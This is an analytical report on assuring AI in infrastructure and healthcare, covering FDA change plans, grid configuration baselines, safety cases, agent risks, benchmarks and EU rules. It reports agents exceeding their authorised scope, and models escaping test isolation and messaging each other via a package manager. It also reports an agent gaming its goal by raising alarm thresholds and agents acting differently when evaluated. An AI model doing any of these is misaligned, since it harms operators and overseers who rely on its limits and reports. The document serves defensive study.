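A staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. The new version runs silently beside the old one for four weeks, then one hospital uses it, and then the other hospitals do. Only about 28 strokes occur in four weeks, which is too few to confirm the new version's sensitivity, but that period is long enough to show whether some scans never arrive or the number of alerts has doubled.

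The group also keeps the old version ready for rollback and decides who may order a rollback at night. Rollback also restores the old version's faults, which here would include a sensitivity of 65 per cent on the new scanner, so the plan has to include the radiologists' priority reading. Finally, the team revises the assurance case by attaching the new results to the new version, marking the old results as evidence about the old version, and adding the second scanner to the baseline.

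### Approval in advance: the FDA's change control plans

American law has allowed the second policy since December 2022, when Congress added a section on predetermined change control plans to the law on medical devices. A maker normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but it does not need to make a new submission if it follows a plan that the FDA has authorised for the change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, and the August 2025 edition keeps them.

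| Part | What the maker sets out | Example for the stroke software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned, and the performance expected after each | Support for one more type of scanner, with sensitivity of at least 85% |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand | Test on scans from several hospitals that supplied no training data |
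| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks | Retraining may harm results on older scanners, so test these separately |

The maker also has to show which part of the protocol covers each planned change. The recommendations apply to both manual and automatic updates. The FDA added a section on version tracking when it finalised its guidance, according to *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024). A hospital needs to know which version it is running, because test results for one version may not apply to another.

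A plan could probably cover retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another scanner, and extending use to a subgroup of the patients the device is already intended for. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasises that a plan isn't blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A maker that skips a step in its protocol has departed from the plan and can't rely on it. The FDA can also require notice if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

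Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, only 28 (17 per cent) had such a plan, and 15 of those were in radiology. The FDA did not issue its final guidance until December that year, so the figure mostly describes early adopters. It also counts plans, not the updates that makers went on to release.

One update that did go through a plan was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease without invasive tests. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the new version could not perform worse than the previous one by more than a set margin in any subgroup.

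The first condition matters because small losses can add up. If each version may be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 85 to 65 per cent even though each one passed. Fixed targets prevent this. Similarly, the law requires competitors who seek clearance by comparison with an updated device to compare against the version that preceded the updates.

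These pre-release checks don't show how an updated device performs afterwards in hospitals with other scanners and patients, which is the evidence a sceptic would want. The FDA has finalised its advice on planning changes to a device, but its advice on detecting when a change is needed is less advanced. Its January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices covers plans for detecting data drift after a device goes on sale, as *From Bench to Bedside* notes. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the FDA's second-priority list, which the agency works on if resources permit. In April 2026 a senior official, Tarver, said that it was still planned, according to MedTech Dive. On 1 October the FDA moved it up to its top priorities for the next 12 months, Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

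Assurance may soon have to depend more on monitoring. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, whose behaviour can change with the underlying model, its instructions or the documents it retrieves. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before authorisation and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no policy and notes that makers may need to monitor another company's foundation model as well as their own product. Accepting more uncertainty before authorisation is reasonable only where monitoring detects problems quickly enough. A small hospital that confirms one stroke a week would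 need 91 weeks to detect the fall from 85 to 75 per cent.

Other regulators are moving in the same direction. The EU's AI Act also exempts changes that a provider defined in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, agreed principles for change plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. In 2024 it began the AI Airlock, a more exploratory scheme in which makers and regulators work through problems with real products. One of the first projects, from the company Newton's Tree, concerned a service that monitors hospital AI tools for declining performance. A few pilots like this can show whether such monitoring is practical, but regulators would need results from many products over several years to find out how often pre-approved updates make a device worse.

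### The update that a grid's baseline misses

Power companies already have a strict process for changes. Under CIP-010, one of NERC's security standards, a utility must record a baseline configuration for its more important control systems. In version 4 of the standard, the baseline covers the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports, and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any change that departs from the baseline, and check that the change hasn't weakened security. For the systems with the highest impact, it must also look for unrecorded changes at least every 35 days.

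Suppose a utility uses an assistant to check planned outages for conflicts. A small program on the utility's server sends each question to a model on the vendor's computers, and the vendor then replaces the model.

| Item | Monday | Tuesday | In the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 11.3 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Vendor's program | 4.2 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Open network port | 443 | 443 | Yes |
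| Security patches | September set | September set | Yes |
| Vendor's model | Spring version | Autumn version | No |
| Vendor's instructions to the model | List every possible conflict | Keep answers short | No |

On Tuesday the assistant may leave out a conflict it would have listed on Monday. When the utility compares the server with its baseline, it finds no difference, so it has no reason to test anything and still complies with the standard. If the model had been a file on the utility's own server, the update would probably have changed a software version and triggered a review.

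Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's article from September 2026, describes a similar case, in which an employee connects an approved tool to a new source of data. It recommends starting with an inventory of every AI tool, the data it uses and the work it influences. Some of these tools fall outside NERC's standards but can still affect operations.

A utility can close much of the gap by adding the model's version, instructions, data sources and permissions to its own baseline, and by requiring the vendor to announce changes to any of them. It should also check for unannounced changes, for example by putting the same 200 outage questions to the assistant every night and comparing the answers with a list that engineers have approved. If an update makes the assistant wrong on 2 per cent of such questions, the set has a 98 per cent chance of including at least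 one error. Because language models vary their answers, the utility would have to compare the conflicts listed rather than the wording. A backdoor would probably escape this check too.

### Assurance cases that reopen

Detecting a change helps little unless someone knows which conclusions depended on what changed. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli addressed this in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015) by proposing four activities to keep a safety case up to date during operation: identifying the doubts that could undermine it, monitoring data about them, analysing how the data affects confidence in each claim, and responding by changing the system or the argument.

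For example, the assurance case for the battery with a trusted controller assumes that the flow on the line rises by at most 2 megawatts per second. Suppose a monitor records a rise of 2.3. The decision logic switches to the trusted controller when a check finds more than 92 megawatts, so the flow could be 92 at one check and 94.3 at the next, a second later. It could then increase by another 6.9 in the three seconds the trusted controller needs to stop the rise, reaching 101.2, above the line's limit of 100. The case therefore no longer supports the claim that the battery never overloads the line, although nothing has gone wrong yet. Engineers would test whether the trusted controller can still stop the faster rise in three seconds. If so, lowering the threshold to 90 megawatts would keep the flow to 99.2 at most. The claim that the AI system can't bypass the switch needs no new work.

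Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, want software to handle much of this. They cite earlier research which found that people still maintain safety cases largely by hand, that this is costly and prone to error, and that analyses of a change tend to be too pessimistic, so teams repeat work unnecessarily. Their framework attaches labels to each claim that a program can read, and uses them in three phases:

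- At design time, the labels record which proof or test supports a claim, what it assumes, and how much effort it would take to produce the evidence again.
- During operation, one kind of monitor checks the assumptions and another tracks a confidence score. If an assumption fails, or the score drops below a limit such as 0.95, the claim reopens.
- After an update or a persistent alarm, the software sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then rank the work by cost and importance to safety, and decide whether each claim needs a new proof, a simulation or a review by people.

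The researchers demonstrated only the first phase. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store, measuring radiation at four points along a fixed route. A supervising controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. A verifier checked all 209 states in the controller's model and showed that it can't get stuck. A second tool calculated probabilities, such as the chance that the robot will enter a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves a change to this tool's list of properties, a program repeats the calculations and rebuilds the matching part of the assurance case.

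This would prevent the common mistake of changing a requirement but leaving the old result in the argument. But engineers still added the labels and linked the first verifier's results by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the monitors, the automatic analysis of changes and any learning component to future work. The study supports the claim that a computer can keep an argument consistent with its proofs. Nobody has tested whether the monitors would reopen the right claims in a working plant, and the confidence score still can't reflect a hazard that nobody has listed.

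### Learning from incidents

An incident often reveals an assumption that no monitor was checking. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal cyber tests and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ampyx Cyber recounts that the models passed messages to one another through an internal package manager, a service that supplies software to other machines. A utility may have a similar service that every isolated server can reach. Its security team should add that data flow to the diagram and ask who could use it to send messages.

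Before revising a threat model, the team needs to know why the model failed to prevent the incident. The reason determines what to change.

| What the team finds | What it revises |
|---|---|
| The route was missing from the diagram | The diagram, and every other system that has the same connection |
| The team had listed the threat but ranked it low | The estimates of cost and consequence, including those for similar threats |
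| A control existed on paper but didn't work | The evidence for that control, and how often someone tests it |
| The control worked, but too slowly | The alarms, the permissions and who may act without approval |
| There was no attacker | The hazard analysis, and then any control that covers both causes |

Near misses should be handled the same way. If an operator notices that the control-room assistant has quoted the manual for an old relay, nobody gets hurt and no security alarm goes off. The utility will learn from the mistake only if operators can easily report it and the report reaches the people who maintain both analyses.

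NIST's Internal Report 8621, which followed a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, contains a road map for revising SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one part on cyberattacks that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans guidance on logging changes to models, tracing where data and models came from, and sharing technical evidence between organisations. Sharing would help most where many operators use the same model, because they could use an incident at one utility to correct their own threat models.

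The workshop's participants noted that investigators want to keep records of the questions put to an AI system, its answers and its actions, but these records may contain patients' details or diagrams of the grid. A hospital could keep the full record for a short period with strict limits on access, and extend that period only for cases under investigation. The road map has no deadlines, so operators who don't want to wait for a procedure have to write their own.

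### What would settle the dispute

The choice between the two policies depends largely on how much harm occurs while an update waits for approval and how much harm bad updates cause before someone withdraws them. In the stroke example, a 10-percentage-point loss of sensitivity means 0.7 more missed strokes a week, so a 26-week wait for re-approval results in about 18 missed strokes. Suppose instead that the maker can release the update at once, but one update in ten is faulty and leaves sensitivity 20 points below the original level for 13 weeks. Each faulty update would also cause about 18 missed strokes, but the average over all updates would be about two.

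With these invented figures, advance approval is much better. If the existing model is still working well, waiting is better, because patients lose only a possible improvement, while a faulty update does as much damage as before. A regulator could therefore allow quick repairs where monitoring has confirmed a decline, and require a full review of updates meant only to improve a model that already works well.

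Regulators could measure both quantities. They could require makers with change plans to report performance at a fixed group of sites before and after each update, separately for each scanner and patient group. Releasing updates to hospitals in random order would help separate the effect of an update from that of other changes, such as a busy winter. The FDA could also estimate the share of pre-approved updates that it would have refused, by choosing updates at random and giving them the full review afterwards. If it reviewed 60 and would have refused none, the true share would probably be below 5 per cent. If it would have refused ten, the plans would need much tighter limits.

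Averages like these can't determine whether to allow updates to a function whose failure could black out a region, because one faulty update might outweigh the benefit of all the good ones. The case for freezing such a function is strong, provided the frozen part is small. A battery's owner could approve each change to the trusted controller and its switch separately, and let the vendor retrain the AI system under an agreed process. Monitors would still have to check the assumptions behind the frozen part, because the grid around it will keep changing.

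## Can general-purpose models and agents be given operational roles?

The battery's AI system has one job, and engineers can state its limits in megawatts, so the owner can freeze the switch and let the vendor retrain the rest. A general-purpose large language model, by contrast, can summarise alarms, draft a switching plan and answer a question about overtime, and an agent built on it can act on its own output. Engineers disagree about whether such systems should have any part in operating infrastructure.

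Some would keep general-purpose models and agents out of every decision that affects safety. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries issued on 30 April, comes close to this view. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It also suggests dropping some low-value tasks, since that may be safer than automating them.

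Others would allow language models to advise operators, with checks on the advice. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) argues for this in American control rooms, where about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, far more than operators can read. The paper proposes combining a language model with a digital twin, a simulation of the grid, and calls for rigorous testing and human oversight. For example, the simulation could reject a plan that would overload a line before the plan reaches an operator.

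A third group would give agents operational roles gradually, because people won't be able to keep up. According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's workshop in May 2026 warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to an American government request for information, predicts that without better methods for securing agents, adoption will either stall because of excessive caution or move too fast until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

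The argument that agents are needed for their speed applies only to some decisions. Protection relays must act within a fraction of a second, but conventional relays already do this, and a language model usually takes seconds to answer. When an outage is planned for next week, a person has time to review the plan. Agents could help most with decisions that take minutes, such as working out which of 300 alarms in a storm share a cause. If agents can fail faster than people can respond, that is also a reason not to let them operate the controls.

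### What is new for assurance

An insulin pump's software receives a few numbers whose ranges engineers can state, whereas a language model accepts any text. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word requests. Nearly all are nonsense, but nobody can specify in advance which ones operators will type. Engineers therefore have no defined set of inputs to use in a proof and no clear population from which to sample tests.

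An agent's task is just as open-ended. The allied agencies give "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of a goal, and the agent chooses the steps. An agent that takes six steps, using one of ten tools at each, has a million possible sequences, and some are dangerous even though each step is harmless alone. Silencing an alarm and restarting a pump are both routine, but restarting a pump after silencing its overheating alarm may destroy the pump.

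Outputs also vary between attempts at the same request. If an agent finds the right way to isolate a transformer in 95 per cent of attempts, a tester who asks once will probably see it succeed, but the chance of eight successes in a row is only 66 per cent. Engineers therefore have to repeat each test many times. ExecutiveGov notes that the variation also hampers investigators, who may be unable to reproduce an incident.

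Hidden instructions in documents and unannounced vendor changes also affect a model that only gives advice, but an agent may act on the result before anyone reads it. An operator has to trust ordinary software to carry out its instructions, and *Agent Security RFI* points out that an operator using an agent also has to trust the agent's judgement.

### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the security risks of AI agents into five groups. Their examples come mostly from office work, such as procurement and customer support. The table gives hypothetical equivalents from infrastructure, each with a safeguard the guidance recommends.

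| Group | Infrastructure example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege: the agent has more access than its task needs | An agent that repairs radio settings in one town has rights over every mast in the country. A contractor who may only write tickets asks it to switch off a distant mast, and it does | Grant the narrowest rights possible, and let them expire when the task ends |
| Design and configuration: someone set up permissions or boundaries badly | A hospital's agent checks a nurse's access rights only at the start of a shift. She changes wards at noon, and it can still edit records on the old ward | Check permission before every action |
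| Behaviour: the agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted | A utility asks an agent to reduce the number of active alarms at a substation, and it raises the alarm thresholds | State what the agent must not do, and test for shortcuts |
| Structure: errors spread between connected agents and tools | A forecasting agent fills a gap in the wind data with an invented figure. A planning agent then schedules too little reserve, and a checking agent approves the plan using the same figure | Confirm critical facts from several sources |
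| Accountability: nobody can trace what caused an action | Three vendors' agents adjust a hospital's ventilation, and an operating theatre loses air pressure. Each vendor's log covers only its own agent | Keep one log of all the agents' actions, which none of them can alter |

The agencies call the first example a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted agent that someone with fewer rights misuses. The misuse is hard to detect because the log shows an authorised agent doing something it had permission to do.

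The guidance advises organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to extend an agent's access and independence in phases. Continuous evaluation should determine when to extend or withdraw them. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and all high-impact actions should require it. A mobile operator might first let the radio agent read measurements, then propose repairs, then change one setting within a narrow range at a few masts where the old setting is easy to restore.

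However, this advice relies on evaluations that the guidance describes as immature. Their results may change with slight rewording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. The agencies say such gaps make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. If a utility grants an agent another permission each time it passes a test, the tests may be too easy to justify the added access. Operators should therefore limit the damage possible in each phase through the agent's permissions, which engineers can check, rather than rely on its test scores.

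The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check the first. This adds little protection if both run on the same model, because one misleading document could cause errors in both.

### What experiments have measured

Power engineers have an advantage in testing agents because they can often recalculate the answer. Trashchenkov (2026) explains in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* that an agent can argue eloquently for a relay setting that would disconnect the wrong part of the grid, and that both a person skimming the explanation and a second language model grading it may miss the error. The benchmark therefore gives no points for the explanation. It covers 41 kinds of task, from calculating short-circuit currents to restoring supply after a fault. The agent receives structured data and returns a structured answer, and a program recalculates the relevant quantities and lists any limits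 the answer violates.

Of the three agents Trashchenkov compared, the strongest scored close to the maximum, while one that used a smaller, openly available model did worse. In further tests, the cheaper, local or open models that companies often try first still made substantial errors. So if a utility wants to keep working without the cloud, the model it can run on its own servers may not be the one that scored well. The tasks are also compact. About half of the checks use deliberately simplified models, and none uses a full grid simulator. When every agent failed the same task, Trashchenkov suspected the task or the checking program, and this led him to a bug in one of his own checks.

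*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks in which an agent must find evidence in different kinds of material and each step depends on earlier ones. The best model reached a joint accuracy of only 74.2 per cent. Performance varied across five stages: discovering the evidence, retrieving its content, using tools, reasoning and submitting an answer. If these stages were independent and equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 94 per cent of the time to give that result. Together the two benchmarks suggest that strong models can solve a well-defined problem with clean data but have more trouble when they must assemble the problem themselves, as they often would in a control room.

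An accuracy figure doesn't distinguish a harmless mistake from one that leaves a line overloaded. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) try to measure the difference by asking an agent to find the most dangerous pairs of simultaneous outages on a test grid with 39 buses. The grid has 46 lines and other branches that could fail, which gives 1,035 possible pairs. The tests cover eight patterns of demand and generation. The agent can check only 80 pairs with a simulator and report only 20. Checking 80 at random would find one or two of the 20 worst pairs on average.

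Three scores separate what the agent found from what it reported. Suppose its 80 checks include 15 of the 20 worst pairs. It reports ten of these, adds two others from the worst 20 that it never checked, and fills the remaining eight places on its list with milder pairs.

| Score | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Worst pairs the agent checked | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Submitted | Worst pairs in its report | 12 of 20, or 60% |
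| Backed by evidence | Worst pairs it both checked and reported | 10 of 20, or 50% |

The third score is the most useful to an operator, because the two unchecked pairs were guesses that happened to be right.

Mylonas and colleagues also define a "false-safe rate", the share of dangerous pairs missing from the agent's evidence-backed report. They count the worst 5 per cent of pairs, or 52, as dangerous. The agent can report only 20, so even a perfect one misses 32 and has a false-safe rate of 62 per cent. The rate can therefore rank agents, but it isn't the probability that an agent will tell an operator that a dangerous grid is safe. A second version gives more weight to the worst omissions.

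The researchers compared GPT-5.5 and three locally run models with simple scripts. The agents differed in how well they found the worst pairs of lines, and in whether they used all their checks, repeated any, or submitted a report. Submission matters because an operator can't use findings the agent doesn't report. The simulation ignores voltage limits, and the grid is small enough for an ordinary program to check all 1,035 pairs. An agent could be more useful on a grid with 10,000 lines, which has about 50 million pairs, but it should have to outperform both a conventional screening program and a human engineer.

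These results are weak evidence about hospitals, where no program can recalculate whether a patient was ready to leave intensive care. A silent trial, like the one that tested ChatGPT and Gemini on discharge decisions, can compare a model's answers with those of doctors, but doctors are sometimes wrong too. A trial should report premature and late discharges separately rather than as a single error rate, because keeping a patient an extra day occupies a bed, while discharging one a day early can be fatal.

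Mobile operators can measure dropped calls before and after a repair, but this comparison alone would overstate the effect of an agent such as Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, because some faults clear on their own. If 40 per cent of faults disappear within an hour, an agent that does nothing will seem to repair 40 per cent of them. An operator could avoid this error by randomly assigning faults to the agent or to the usual procedure. It should also count repairs that cut off callers separately from those that don't work.

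### Uninstructed and misled agents

Between July and October 2026, four leading companies disclosed about 30 cases of agents exceeding their authorised scope during developers' tests that year, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company's co-founder. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling these "SI control incidents".

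In a control incident, the AI system itself causes the trouble, for example by moving physical equipment without authority, whereas an ordinary cyber incident involves someone attacking a system. The AI system's action must be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Harm from a hidden instruction therefore doesn't count, nor, as National Law Review notes, does harm from a backdoor. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

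Suppose the radio agent switches off a mast during the evening rush and callers lose their signal. An attacker may have hidden the command in a ticket. Alternatively, a genuine ticket may have asked the agent to clear a fault quickly, and the agent found that a restart was the fastest way. The two causes need different remedies.

| | Misled agent | Uninstructed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look first | Who wrote the ticket, and which other agents read it | Which goal and permissions made the restart possible |
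| Remedy that helps only here | Block the attacker's account and check where tickets come from | Rewrite the goal and test for similar shortcuts |
| Remedy that helps in both cases | Prevent the agent from switching off masts at busy times | The same |

For everything the agent has permission to do, the team can ask what would happen if an attacker caused the agent to do it, and what would happen if the agent did it with no attacker involved. A threat model that lists only attackers would omit the second case, and a list of control incidents would omit the first.

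AI agents also take uninstructed actions outside laboratories. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case in which a customer asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant booked them further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't undo the removal. In a hospital, the same behaviour could move a patient down the list for a scan.

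The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* points out that the October practices are aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The TechRadar article objects that this leaves out the companies whose systems the agents reached, and that the definition leaves out misled agents. Separating misled agents from other cases is still sensible, because engineers have to fix the two causes differently. The article's practical advice is more useful to a utility. It recommends keeping the logs of the systems an agent acts on where the agent can't reach them, and checking the agent's own account of events.

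After an incident, the practices call for confirming that the strengthened controls would have stopped it, for example by replaying the agent's actions. A mobile operator should replay the recorded commands against the new controls rather than give the agent the same ticket again, because the agent may act differently the second time and leave the controls untested.

### Which of the six approaches still work

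Formal verification works worst for general-purpose models, because nobody can yet prove much about models this large or define a good answer to every question. Engineers can still verify the conventional program that filters the agent's commands. They can also check each proposed switching plan against the grid's equations, as Trashchenkov's benchmark does, without examining the model that produced it.

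Runtime assurance works where a limit is a number, such as a voltage or how many masts may be off at once, but it works badly on written advice. Although a filter can reject a setting of 1.07 when the limit is 1.05, it can't reliably detect a missing warning, because that requires knowing which warnings the answer needed.

Security threat modelling works well for general-purpose models if the team assumes that an attacker may control everything the model writes. The team then only has to trace what the model's account can reach, and doesn't have to predict what the model will do. Hazard analysis also still applies, and the allied agencies recommend both STPA and STPA-Sec for agents. But STPA requires the team to answer four questions about every control action, so the team needs a list of actions. For an agent with 12 permitted commands, that means 48 questions. If the agent can write and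 run any program, no such list exists. Restricting an agent's tools therefore makes the analysis possible as well as limiting the damage the agent can do.

Joint modelling becomes more important as agents become more common, because agents from several vendors may run on one company's model and pass work to one another. Vendors' secrecy remains an obstacle to joint modelling.

An assurance case can still organise the argument, but the operator won't be able to complete every part of it. AMLAS, York's method for learned components, requires records of the training data and of how developers built the model, and the vendor of a commercial language model holds those records. Nobody outside the vendor has the evidence needed to show that the agent makes good repairs. The operator therefore has to argue for a narrower claim, such as that the agent can't switch off more than one mast at a time,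 which requires evidence only about the operator's own permissions and controls.

### What would justify moving from adviser to controller

An operator should first measure how much delay human approval adds. If a radio fault lasts three hours on average, removing the approval step shortens it by less than 6 per cent when the wait for an engineer's approval is ten minutes, and by two-thirds when the wait is two hours. Only the longer wait makes a serious case for letting an agent act alone, and even then a faster approval rota might achieve most of the gain.

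The operator also needs evidence about severe errors. Suppose it will accept at most one repair in 1,000 that blocks emergency calls. By the rule of three, the agent must handle about 3,000 varied faults without such an error to support that limit, which takes 150 days at 20 faults a day. If the vendor replaces the model every 90 days, the agent will have handled only 1,800 faults before the count restarts, enough to support a limit of one in 600. The operator may therefore never collect enough evidence to end the probation of an agent whose model keeps changing.

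The operator could negotiate for a fixed version, or it could put the strict requirement on a conventional program, as with the battery's trusted controller and switch. That program would refuse any command that would leave an area without emergency coverage.

Attack tests should be interpreted differently from ordinary tests, because a security team that fails to mislead an agent in two weeks has shown only that the attack would take that team longer. It is safer to assume that an attacker has all the agent's permissions and assess what they could do before someone revoked them. If the possible harm is unacceptable, the agent shouldn't have those permissions, however well it scores in tests.

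For a hospital, the evidence would have to come from patients. Suppose 2 per cent of patients discharged from intensive care return within two days, and the hospital wants to rule out a rise to 3 per cent if a model makes the discharge decisions. If the model is as good as the doctors, a randomised trial would need about 2,400 patients in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out that rise. A successful trial would justify letting the model decide discharges in hospitals like those in the trial, but it would not justify letting the model adjust drug doses.

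Good results might also make the agent unnecessary for much of the work. If it has correctly repaired the same kind of fault 3,000 times in much the same way, engineers can probably write that procedure as an ordinary program, with fixed inputs and a version that changes only when they choose. The agent would then be left with the unusual faults, where its flexibility is most valuable but its record is shortest, so an engineer should keep approving those repairs.

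## Should operators follow voluntary frameworks or binding rules?

Outside medicine and nuclear power, few laws require anyone to check an AI component before operators deploy it in critical infrastructure. A mobile operator may require an engineer to approve unusual repairs by an AI agent, then drop that rule when staff are short. A system's owner also usually decides whether to write a threat model, a hazard analysis or an assurance case, and who can read it.

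Many sector bodies and government agencies think guidance suits this field better than law, because equipment varies and models change faster than legislation. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session on one of its frameworks, argues that priorities differ between healthcare, retail and critical infrastructure, and that an AI measure that is urgent today may soon be normal business practice.

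Others reply that a voluntary commitment gives no assurance if nobody audits it. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person. The driver stops just in time, but has no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The article accepts that manufacturers can follow technical standards voluntarily, but argues that standards can't create protections that legislation doesn't guarantee.

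Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the binding rules in the EU's AI Act demand too much of high-risk systems, and that this year's amendment to the Act mostly bought time.

### What the voluntary frameworks ask for

The joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA and ASD's ACSC has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
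- Consider whether there is a good case for using it in OT, and what data and vendors it would depend on.
- Establish governance, and test the system thoroughly.
- Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The technical advice is more specific: a plant should push data out to the model, so that the model has no standing access to the control network. Operators should test the AI system on separate equipment before using it in production, and give it its own identity in the logs. They should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation, and limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. The firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

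An operator that followed all of the agencies' guidance would have an inventory of its AI components, a comparison with older technology, test results, fallback thresholds and a revised incident plan. But the agencies say every step is voluntary, and the guidance doesn't set up a body to inspect the results. The agencies also acknowledge that current international standards for AI are mostly aimed at office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety certifications operational technology requires.

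*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST is preparing a framework on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. It will guide operators towards particular risk management practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. It will also cover needs that are less common in office software, such as deterministic behaviour and graceful degradation. No draft appears to have been published, so operators can't yet apply the framework. NIST is also revising the general framework that this one builds on, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

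The other framework, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is further along. It goes through the outcomes in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework and adds what changes when an organisation secures AI systems, uses AI for defence, or faces attackers who use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives power grids that use AI to balance loads as an example of systems to secure. A utility could use the profile to list the outcomes it already achieves and those it still has to work on.

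The draft gave every outcome a priority from 1 to 3. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, which showed that the priorities were unclear. NIST now prefers to remove them. This would make the profile easier to use in different sectors, but it would also make it harder for an outsider to argue that a utility had left the most important work undone. Some commenters, by contrast, suggested minimum standards for matters such as agents' privileges and recovery tests. In mid-November 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

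The most detailed voluntary scheme for power companies is SAFERai.power, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, launched in August 2026. It will consist of a risk framework, evidence templates and an open-source assessment tool. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* describes a "risk file" as the main document for each significant use of AI. The file covers the system's purpose, data, limitations, autonomy, test results, monitoring and incidents, and the events that should trigger a reassessment. The scheme distinguishes advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use, and requires stronger safeguards as a system gains access and authority to change things.

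According to T&D World, the scheme has more than 25 founding members, including large utilities, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the standards body NERC. Their involvement makes it more likely that people will use the templates. However, companies that sell AI are helping to write the questions they will have to answer, and the scheme gives nobody the power to refuse a system if the answers are poor.

Version 1.0 is due 13 to 18 months into the programme, and the full toolkit in 2028. The EU's much-delayed duties for AI in infrastructure start earlier, in December 2027, which weakens the argument that voluntary frameworks keep up with technology better than binding rules do.

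### What the EU's AI Act covers

Legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, which includes critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

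The entry on critical infrastructure covers only AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The table applies this description to some typical systems.

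| System | Likely position under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| Model that closes a gas valve when it detects dangerous pressure | High-risk from December 2027 |
| Model that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients | High-risk from December 2027, under the entry on essential services |
| Software that detects strokes on scans | High-risk from August 2028, as a medical device that needs outside assessment |
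| Model that detects intruders on a grid's network | Outside, if used only for cybersecurity |
| Forecaster that helps a grid operator plan its reserves | Probably outside, because it protects nothing directly |
| AI system that decides when a battery releases power | Uncertain, because it isn't there for protection but its failure could overload a line |

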